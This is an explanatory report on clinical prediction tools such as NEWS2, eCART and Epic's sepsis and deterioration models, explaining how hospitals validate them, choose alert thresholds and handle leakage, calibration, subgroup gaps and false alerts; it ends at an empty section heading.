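# Predictive algorithms for intensive-care beds and patient alarms: validation, errors and oversight

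## How hospital alarms, risk scores and bed-allocation tools work

Hospitals use software to spot patients who are getting worse, sound bedside alarms, and help staff decide who needs an intensive-care bed. Most of these patients start on a general ward, where one nurse looks after several people and checks each of them every few hours. An intensive-care unit has far more staff per patient and machines that can take over from failing lungs or kidneys, but it has few beds. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) examined 362,926 admissions to seven US hospital campuses. In 4.6% of them, the patient died on a ward or went straight from a ward to intensive care. Delays in moving such patients to intensive care are associated with longer stays and more deaths, which is the main reason hospitals want earlier warnings.

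In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of US acute-care hospitals outside the federal system reported using predictive models through their electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier. That figure includes models that predict missed appointments or help with billing, but about 92% of the hospitals with any such model, or roughly two-thirds of all hospitals, used one to predict the course or risks of inpatients. Predictive models were more common in hospitals that belonged to multi-hospital systems (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, so these are estimates. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* that England, by contrast, required a single scoring system, NEWS2, for adults in acute hospitals.

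### Four kinds of system

The oldest and simplest of these tools is the alarm on a bedside monitor. A clip on the patient's finger estimates blood oxygen saturation, a nurse sets a lower limit, such as 90%, and the monitor sounds when the reading drops below it. Other alarms respond to a pattern, such as a dangerous heart rhythm. The monitor responds to the signal at that moment, so a clip slipping off a cold finger can set off the same alarm as a real drop in the patient's oxygen.

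A deterioration score combines many measurements into one number that estimates a patient's risk of death, transfer to intensive care or a similar event, and it is updated throughout the stay. For example, eCART, sold by the US company AgileMD, recalculates a score from 0 to 100 whenever new data reach the patient's record. When a score crosses a chosen threshold, staff get a message, here called an alert to distinguish it from a monitor's alarm.

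Sepsis alerts work in much the same way but are designed to detect one condition, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a recent example, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Bayesian Health (2026), which sells TREWS, announced on 12 May 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it. According to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, it can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. Medical Device Network reports that TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases early and that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded promptly to its alerts than when they did not. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

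Bed-allocation tools are more varied. Some estimate when patients will leave. If each of sixteen patients in an intensive-care unit has a 25% chance of leaving by tomorrow, a manager can expect about four beds to become free. Others estimate which patients may need to be admitted. Engineers working with Oxford University Hospitals built a prototype that combines admissions data, vital signs and laboratory results to show staff which ward patients are at risk of an unplanned move to intensive care. They tested it on past records, and no clinician used its output to make decisions.

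### From a measurement to a bed

In an invented example, a healthcare assistant checks a 68-year-old woman two days after bowel surgery. The patient is breathing 22 times a minute, with an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a systolic blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 104 and a temperature of 38.3°C. She is awake and not confused, and none of these readings is alarming by itself.

The points table in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives her 2 points for breathing, 1 each for oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, and 0 for consciousness. Her total is 6, above the threshold of 5 for an urgent review. If the assistant guesses a breathing rate of 18 instead of counting it, the total falls to 4, too low to trigger an urgent review. The error also postpones her next check, because the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to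 the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) specifies observations at least hourly for totals of 5 or more, but only every four to six hours for totals of 1 to 4.

Staff may enter a measurement into the record late, under the wrong name, or not at all. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe how the current version of eCART, which works from the record, handles the gaps. It carries the last known value forward, so yesterday's blood result can feed into today's score. It drops blood gases and lactate after 24 hours, since doctors tend to order those tests only for patients who are already deteriorating. One of the three health systems in the validation had more gaps in its breathing-rate trends than the others, and the model separated sick from stable patients least well there. The gaps may not be the whole reason, but the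 highest breathing rate of the past day is the most important variable in the model.

NEWS2 can produce a wrong score even when a patient's readings are recorded correctly. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and their doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88–92%. On the ordinary scale, such a patient gets 5 points at 90% on supplemental oxygen, even though that saturation is within the target range. NEWS2 therefore has a second oxygen scale, which a clinician must choose. Choosing it for the wrong patient is more dangerous than failing to choose it when it is needed, because a saturation of 90% then adds no points to the score.

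The score is next compared with a threshold chosen by the hospital. Our patient qualifies for urgent review at a threshold of 5, but nothing would happen yet if the hospital had chosen 7. Somebody then has to receive the alert. At four of the seven campuses that Edelson and colleagues studied, alerts went to the phones of rapid response nurses, whose team comes to the ward when a patient is in trouble. An alert can reach a nurse who has gone off shift, arrive too late to be useful, or be ignored because there are so many others.

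A ward nurse may have information that the software lacks, such as that the patient has just climbed the stairs. A nurse may also be reassured by a low score even though the patient looks very ill. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff that concern about a patient overrides the score, and that they should record their reasons when they do not act on the score. At 5 or 6 points, a ward doctor or acute-team nurse reviews the patient and decides whether to call in people with critical-care skills. At 7 or more, a team with those skills comes as an emergency, and the patient usually moves to a unit with closer care. The emergency response fails if the team is busy elsewhere, so the College wants the team available around the clock and free of other duties.

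In the systems described here, a clinician makes the final decision about who gets a bed. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) write in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* that decision-support software cannot at present replace clinicians at the bedside. They reviewed the field but did not survey hospitals, so there may be exceptions. Software can still affect who gets a bed by determining which patients the team sees first, because a patient nobody has reviewed is not considered for one.

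An error at this step can also affect models built later. If the unit is full and our patient recovers on the ward, her record contains neither a death nor a transfer. A developer who builds a model from such records will count her as a patient who did not deteriorate.

### Points from a committee, weights from data

NEWS2 is a hand-built score. Its designers compared the points in several existing systems and adjusted them using clinical opinion, then checked how often different totals would trigger an alert and how well those totals predicted death in hospital. A nurse can check the sum on paper. One advantage over single-limit alarms is that moderate abnormalities add up, so a patient can reach 12 points without an extreme value in any one measurement.

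*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* criticises NEWS2 for leaving out age, frailty and laboratory results and for producing many false positives. The College had considered adding points for age but was not convinced that the evidence justified them.

With a learned score, an algorithm sets the weights from past patients. The older method is logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement $x_i$ by a fitted weight $b_i$, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability:

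$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

The first version of eCART in clinical use worked this way. The current version, eCARTv5, uses boosted trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is the breathing rate above 24? is the patient on oxygen?) that ends in a number. The algorithm builds the trees one at a time, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones, and calculates the score from the sum of their numbers. Such a model can account for combinations, for example that a fast pulse matters more when blood pressure is falling.

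Churpek and colleagues fitted eCARTv5 to 901,491 admissions, using 97 variables that include trends as well as current values. They divided time into eight-hour blocks and used the data at the start of each block to predict death or transfer during it. The model therefore predicts recorded events rather than illness itself. The study's results supported the model's FDA clearance.

Learned scores do not always perform better than conventional ones. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, eCARTv5 performed best, but the original NEWS did as well as or better than two other commercial AI scores. Several of the study's authors also developed eCART, and one of their listed affiliations is AgileMD, so an independent replication would be useful.

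### What the performance figures mean

In the same study, the original NEWS at a threshold of 5 gave the following counts for the standard measures, scaled down to 1,000 admissions.

| | Died on the ward or moved to intensive care | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 5 | 39 | 279 | 318 |
| Score stayed below 5 | 7 | 675 | 682 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flags, here 39 of 46, or 84% on the unrounded counts. Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged, 675 of 954, or 71%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that the event follows, 39 of 318, or about 12%, so seven in eight flagged patients neither died on the ward nor went to intensive care. Some of those 279 were probably false alarms, while others may have been in real danger and got better because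 staff treated them. By comparison, eCARTv5 at a threshold of 94 flagged 203 patients per 1,000 and caught almost the same number of events.

The figures in the table are based on whether a patient's score ever reached 5 before the event. If the measure is instead whether a single reading of 5 or more came within 24 hours before the event, the sensitivity of NEWS drops from 84% to 52%, and the PPV to 9.5%, at the same hospitals and threshold. Anyone comparing two products has to check which measure each product's figures use.

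The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than one without it. It does not depend on a threshold, and it equals 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In this study, the AUROC was 0.829 for NEWS and 0.895 for eCARTv5. In the larger validation by Churpek and colleagues, across 21 hospitals, it was 0.766 for NEWS and 0.834 for eCARTv5. The same score can have a different AUROC in a different set of patients.

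Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the frequency with which the event occurs. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. A badly calibrated score can still rank patients well, which may be enough for deciding whom to see first. But calibration matters a great deal for the bed forecast above, because if the true chance of leaving is 12% and not 25%, the manager gets two beds instead of four. Reading a score as a percentage is also a mistake. In the Yale hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, death or transfer followed within 24 hours after about 17% of eCARTv5 scores of 94 or higher.

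### Three sources of opacity

Opacity here means that the people who use a system or are affected by it cannot find out how it reaches its output or how well it works. It has at least three sources, and they need different remedies.

A vendor may keep its model secret. When Edelson and colleagues wrote, for example, Epic had not published a peer-reviewed study of how it developed its widely used deterioration index. Such secrecy can hide which patients the model was developed on, its weights and its error rates at each threshold. A hospital can still measure the model's performance itself, which is how Edelson and colleagues were able to test the Epic index. Hospitals do not always know whether they have done so. In the 2024 survey, 15% of those using predictive models answered "don't know" when asked whether they had evaluated them for accuracy.

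Even a published model can be too complex to follow. Churpek and colleagues list all 97 variables of eCARTv5 and show which matter most overall, but no doctor can trace one patient's data through all the decision trees that the model adds together. The doctor therefore cannot see why a patient received a particular score, including whether an outdated blood result raised it. Pinsky and colleagues point to SHapley Additive exPlanations, a method from game theory that estimates how much each variable contributed to a prediction. These estimates help explain how the model calculated the score, but they do not explain the patient's illness.

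Finally, staff may not know that a score shaped a decision. For example, a rapid response nurse might get an alert, examine the patient and phone the intensive-care doctor, who hears only that a colleague is worried. The doctor has no reason to ask about thresholds or missing data, and a patient waiting on another ward has even less reason to. This can happen even with a simple score like NEWS2, because the problem lies in what people tell each other. It also makes research harder to interpret. If staff transfer a patient partly because of a high score, the transfer then counts as evidence that the score was right.

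## Validating a risk score on local patients

A hospital that wants to measure how well a score works on its own patients needs the stored scores, the patients' records and a rule for deciding which predictions were correct. That rule matters a great deal, as do less obvious choices about which patients and scores to count. The Epic Sepsis Model is a good example because several research teams have tested it and got very different results.

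Epic Systems, whose electronic record many US hospitals use, released the first version of the model in 2018. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and checked it on 405,000 patient encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays). Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

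Version 2 of the sepsis model, released in 2022, uses boosted trees, and a hospital can refit it to its own past patients, which is called fine-tuning or localisation. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 1, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version is clearly better, but it is harder to tell from these figures how it would perform in another health system.

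### Define the prediction target

Sepsis has no single definitive test, so a validator has to infer from the record who had it and when it began. Epic judged version 1 against billing codes, which show that the hospital charged for treating sepsis but not the hour it began. A score that rises only after doctors have started treatment can therefore still count as a successful prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but objected that a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and has little clinical meaning.

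For version 2, Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Infection is suspected when a clinician orders a culture of blood or another body fluid and gives at least two doses of antibiotics, the first between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. Organ dysfunction is a change of at least two points on a standard organ-failure score (SOFA) between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. Sepsis begins when a patient first meets the criteria, so every risk score falls either before or after a definite time.

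This target includes only patients whom somebody tested and treated. If the model flags a septic patient whom staff overlooked entirely, the validation counts the alert as a false alarm, even though a warning system is supposed to find such patients. Missing outcomes cause a related problem for tools that rank patients for intensive-care beds.

The choice of sepsis definition also changes the measured performance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, and compared the same scores with three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 (5,832 encounters with sepsis), 0.94 for a definition based on the federal quality-reporting measure (2,366) and 0.85 for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance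 definition (3,881). The federal definition gave the highest AUROC, but alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients met it.

Two papers that both use Sepsis-3 may not have measured the same thing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, uses a much shorter bedside version of the organ-failure score. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) had no culture results in their Berlin data, so they inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. A hospital should therefore write down the exact rule it used and read a sample of records by hand, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35, to see whether the rule picks out the right patients.

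### Check the inputs for leakage

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2 pm, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order raises the score at 2.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 5. In the validation, this counts as nearly three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer that would not be there if the prediction were needed.

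A simple test is to discard every score calculated after clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that Kamran and colleagues did this for version 1 in 2024, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Nearly all of the model's apparent accuracy had come from scores calculated while treatment was under way.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the onset of sepsis back to the earliest order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to 7.1 hours at Michigan. At Oregon Health & Science University the median was 3.4 hours, but the lead was practically zero for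 a quarter of the patients caught there. A lead of several hours helps only if staff respond to the alert, and establishing whether they do takes a different kind of study.

The Mass General Brigham result is less clear. Discarding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but discarding those after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate figure. The model's precision rose in the same analysis, so the mix of remaining patients was probably different. Since version 2 still uses records of the medication patients receive, each hospital should repeat the test on its own data.

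Leakage can also go from the score to the target. A high score can prompt a transfer that is then counted as a correct prediction, and an alert can likewise prompt the cultures and antibiotics that help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. At all four sites that Wong and colleagues studied, version 2 was already sending alerts while version 1 ran silently, so this effect could also have favoured version 2 in the comparison. The team found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Silent running avoids the problem, and Mass General Brigham and Tufts both used it. The four sites could not because they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.

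To install version 2, Mass General Brigham had to match each model input to a field in its own records, and it took an empty oxygen field to mean that the patient was breathing room air. In a hospital where nurses record oxygen somewhere else, the same rule would make patients on oxygen look healthier than they are. Comparing a few dozen patients' model inputs with their charts should reveal a mistake like this before it affects the results.

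### Choose the patients

The validation should cover the patients on whom staff will use the score, because a broader group can make a model look much better. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Such visits raise the AUROC because it is easy to rank a septic patient above somebody with a sprained ankle. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should pay more attention to the lower figure.

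The same effect may explain part of the difference between the four health systems. The model performed best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the median encounter lasted about five hours. It performed worst at Michigan and Oregon, the two sites that contributed only large referral centres, with sicker patients and longer stays. Wong and colleagues also suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient reaches hospital than when it develops during a stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern in an earlier study of version 1. Researchers compared nine hospitals and found that the model performed worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and coexisting illnesses.

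Exclusions need the same attention. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% at Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

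The study then reports results at the threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 54% of all these sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. The exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well the scores work when they are available, and many of the excluded patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert. But a hospital estimating what share of its septic patients the system will flag in advance should use the lower figures, which it can improve by getting blood counts done sooner.

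### Fix the moment of scoring

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. As with NEWS, the results depend on whether validators evaluate whole admissions or individual scores. Admission-level evaluation checks whether the model flagged the patient at any time before the event, while score-level evaluation checks whether the event followed each score within a set period, such as four hours.

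Suppose a score is calculated every 15 minutes, and one patient's score stays above the threshold for the 20 hours before she develops sepsis. Admission-level evaluation counts one correct prediction. Score-level evaluation with a four-hour limit, which treats a high score as correct only if sepsis develops within four hours, counts 16 correct predictions and 64 false alarms. If another patient's score stays high for two days and he never develops sepsis, admission-level evaluation counts one false alarm and score-level evaluation counts 192.

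Wong and colleagues calculated both, using at each site the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity per admission.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per admission | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
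| PPV per admission | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| PPV per score, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 13% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

The last row shows that much of the drop in PPV from 13–26% to 2–4% comes from the four-hour limit. When sepsis at any later time in the stay counts as a success, the PPV per score returns to roughly the admission-level range at every site except Emory. So a high score identifies a patient at raised risk, but it is a poor guide to whether sepsis will begin in the next few hours. The admission-level figures are a fair guide for a list of patients to watch through the day. The four-hour figures are more relevant if each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, because staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

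Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger gap. They ran version 2 silently, without fine-tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts. The AUROC was 0.86 per admission and 0.62 per score, with an eight-hour limit, and the PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%. They argue that admission-level evaluation is biased. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it. Ward staff could not choose scores this way, because they don't know in advance who will develop sepsis or when. The patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, so their scores had little time to reach the threshold by chance.

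Their score-level method was unusually strict. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission, and then averaged them. A model therefore cannot raise its result just by predicting higher risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more common. The hourly calculation and the lack of fine-tuning may explain why their figure is so far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found.

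Admission-level evaluation can also understate a model's performance. Do and colleagues tested their sepsis model on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin. The AUROC was about the same whether they used each patient's highest score or every hourly score. Some patients without sepsis stayed a long time, which gave the model more chances to produce a high score by accident. After the researchers matched patients with and without sepsis for how long the model had observed them, the AUROC based on the highest score rose by 0.08. The direction of the bias thus depends on how long patients in each group stay, so a hospital should report both lengths of stay alongside its results.

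The best way to validate a risk score on local patients is to test it the way the alert will actually work. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) did this for a children's sepsis model in two emergency departments. When the evaluation accounted for the threshold in use and when alerts appeared, the model performed worse than its vendor had reported.

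### Measure discrimination and calibration

The AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the model ranks patients. Because it does not depend on how common sepsis is, it allows comparisons between hospitals, but it does not show how often an alert will be right. For that, a hospital needs its own sepsis rate $\pi$ as well as the sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ at its threshold:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{Se\,\pi}{Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)}$$

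At Michigan, a sensitivity of 0.60, a specificity of 0.83 and sepsis in 4.1% of encounters give the positive predictive value (PPV) of 13% in the table. If sepsis were half as common and nothing else changed, the PPV would be about 7%.

The same score also means different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Both hospitals had fine-tuned the model on their own records, which may partly explain the difference. Tufts had not fine-tuned the model. It used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, and caught 62% of cases.

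To check calibration, a validator sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten of equal size, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who developed sepsis. Dutta and colleagues divided version 2's scores by 100 to treat them as probabilities. They found an average gap of about 0.05 between predicted and observed risk under Sepsis-3, and described the calibration as relatively poor. A gap of five percentage points is large when only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Even at high thresholds that few patients reached, no more than half of the patients flagged had sepsis.

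A hospital can often correct calibration without rebuilding the model. Do and colleagues used isotonic regression, which converts raw scores into probabilities using a curve that is fitted to local patients and never falls as the score rises. This keeps the patients in essentially the same order, so it doesn't improve a model that ranks them badly. Recalibration is worth doing if staff will read the score as a risk, but if they will only see an alert, the error rates at the chosen threshold matter more.

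### Repeat the analysis by subgroup

A model can perform well on average but fail for one group of patients. Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance largely followed the rate of sepsis in each group. This is reassuring about how the model ranks patients, but it does not show how well the model performs for each group at a single threshold.

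In the Tufts results, the AUROC for the youngest patients, those under about 34, was 0.87, slightly better than the overall figure. Yet at the threshold of 25, the model caught only 35% of their sepsis cases, compared with 67% in patients over 69. Young patients tended to have lower scores even when they had sepsis, so a threshold that suited the whole population missed most of their cases. Among the oldest patients, the model raised false alarms for about a third of those who did not develop sepsis. An audit that reported only AUROCs would have rated the model higher for the young than for the old and missed its low sensitivity in the young.

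The differences by race at Tufts were smaller. Sensitivity was 63% for White patients, 60% for Black patients and 59% for Asian patients. But the figure for Black patients is based on only 77 sepsis cases, giving it a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points, so a gap large enough to matter is still possible. A hospital with few cases in a group should say so and collect more data before reporting that the model works equally well for everyone.

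The sepsis label may also be less accurate for some groups of patients. If doctors are slower to order cultures for one group, more of that group's sepsis will go unrecorded under Sepsis-3, and the model's failures to flag those cases will not count as errors. Comparing scores with labels cannot reveal this problem. A hospital could get some idea of its size by reading a sample of records from each group, including those of patients who died without a sepsis label.

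### What results from other hospitals can show

Local validation takes time, so hospitals would like to rely on validation done elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 external validations of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The pooled AUROC for the deterioration index was 0.79, close to Epic's own pooled figure of 0.80. The sepsis model's was 0.65, well below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

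Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, that the current sepsis model allows fine-tuning, and that its own guidance already recommends local validation. Epic is right about which sepsis model was tested. All three studies behind the 0.65 used version 1, and they came from only two places, Michigan and a network of nine hospitals. The result still matters because, by Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 used version 2. Patients in the first group may be getting the weaker model years after its successor came out.

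An average AUROC, such as the deterioration index's 0.79, is a poor guide to how a model will perform on a buyer's own wards. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 between sites, and the deterioration index's from 0.63 to 0.85, although the lowest figure came from a study of 500 COVID-19 patients. Patel and colleagues estimate that, for each model, over 97% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

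In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 had tested the model at a hospital whose data had not been used to build it. The AUROC fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases, with a largest fall of 0.391. In a few studies it rose by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to tell apart.

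These figures may be too optimistic, because researchers are more likely to test a model elsewhere if they expect it to do well there. The AUROC can also stay high when more practical measures fall sharply. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction challenge in which AUROCs fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded well-timed predictions, the models did worse there than making no predictions at all. The evidence is also narrow, because 83% of the validated studies used one or both of two public US databases. The model that Do and colleagues tested was trained on one of these. Its AUROC was 0.84 on held-out patients from the same database and 0.67 in Berlin.

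Moving a model to a new health system does not always cause a large loss of performance. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model developed at Duke Health in four emergency departments in another health system and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 over 205,005 encounters. However, several of the researchers work at Duke, and sepsis models tend to perform best in emergency departments.

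Fine-tuning is the usual remedy when a model performs poorly at a new hospital. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for localising version 2, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. How much this helps is still uncertain. Without fine-tuning, Tufts got an AUROC of 0.86 per admission, in the middle of the range that Wong and colleagues found with it. The hospitals differ in too many ways for that comparison to be conclusive, and none of these three studies ran the tuned and untuned versions on the same patients. A hospital that fine-tunes could test both versions this way during silent running with little extra effort. It should use patients from a later period than those in the training data, as Mass General Brigham did, because a model will look better on patients it was trained on.

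### Report the validation and judge its quality

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. It asks researchers to describe where the data came from, whom they included, how they defined and timed the outcome, which inputs the model used and how they handled missing values. It also asks them to report performance with its uncertainty, including in important subgroups, and to state whether others can obtain the data and code. Many studies omit such basics. For 22 of the 84 validated models in the intensive-care review, researchers did not explain how they had handled missing data.

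Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, from 2025, to judge whether a study's results can be trusted. It has separate questions for building a model and for testing one, and both sets cover the participants and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Patel and colleagues used the original PROBAST, which has almost the same four headings, and rated a study as low risk only if it passed on all of them. The questions include whether every input would be available at the time of prediction and whether any input is also part of the outcome definition. The second question would be a problem for a validation of Epic's version 1 against Sepsis-3, because antibiotic orders are both an input to the model and part of the outcome definition.

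TRIPOD+AI helps readers check a study's work, but a study can satisfy it and still describe a poor model or test a good one badly. Wong and colleagues followed the checklist and reported how many septic patients they had excluded at each site. Without those numbers, readers could not calculate that the 60% sensitivity at Michigan might actually be 42%. A hospital can ask a vendor for the same numbers before buying a model and should produce them for its own validation.

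## Choosing the alert threshold and counting the alerts

Once a hospital knows how a score performs on its own patients, it has to choose the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also sends nurses to more patients who won't. The hospital can work out from statistics how many extra visits it takes to catch one more deteriorating patient, but not whether the catch is worth those visits or who has time to make them. Copying another hospital's threshold is risky, since the threshold at which Epic's sepsis model caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems.

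The choice of threshold also depends on what the alert is for. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2021) describes two uses of the same model. In one, the ordering software assigns patients to intensive care or an ordinary bed, so a missed case can harm a patient whom a doctor would have placed correctly. In the other, a doctor chooses the bed, and the software sends a message only if it predicts that a patient in an ordinary bed will deteriorate. A missed case leaves that patient no worse off than without the software. The model makes the same errors in both uses, but a hospital can tolerate more missed cases when a doctor has already made the decision.

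Staffing also limits the choice of threshold. Suppose a hospital admits 50 ward patients a day, and a rapid response nurse needs 20 minutes to review each patient who triggers an alert. At the hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, the Epic Deterioration Index reached 41 in 33.5% of admissions and 54 in 10.5%. At those rates, a threshold of 41 would mean about 17 new patients and almost six hours of reviews a day, while 54 would mean about five patients and less than two hours. The lower threshold would have caught 82% of deteriorations and the higher one 54%. But a hospital with staff for only two hours of reviews a day would not benefit from the extra alerts at 41, because many of them would wait in a queue.

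### Why most alerts are false

The PPV formula is easier to use here when written as odds, with $\pi$ now standing for the rate of whatever event the score predicts:

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}}=\frac{Se}{1-Sp}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The left side is the number of true alerts for each false one. The first fraction on the right is how many times more often the model flags a case with the event than a case without it. The second fraction depends on how common the event is, so improving the model doesn't change it.

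Edelson and colleagues' main accuracy figures are for individual scores, not admissions. They drew one score at random from each admission, checked whether the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours, and repeated this 100 times. The PPVs they report imply that one of these outcomes followed about 110 of every 10,000 scores. At that rate, the Epic index would give the following results.

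| Per 10,000 scores | Threshold 41 | Threshold 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50.7% | 24.2% |
| Specificity | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| True alerts | 56 | 27 |
| Missed events | 54 | 83 |
| False alerts | 841 | 158 |
| PPV | 6% | 14% |

At a threshold of 41, scores that precede an event are about six times as likely to trigger an alert as scores that don't. But there are 90 scores not followed by an event for each one that is, so staff get about 15 false alerts for each true one. Even a much better model, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would give five false alerts for each true one. At 50% sensitivity, specificity would have to be 99.4% for half of the alerts to be true.

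Small differences in specificity therefore have a large effect on the number of false alerts. Rounding 98.4% down to 98% in the table would raise the estimated false alerts at 54 from 158 to 198. Anyone estimating workload from a vendor's brochure should ask for a specificity figure that includes decimal places.

### Comparing six scores at matched thresholds

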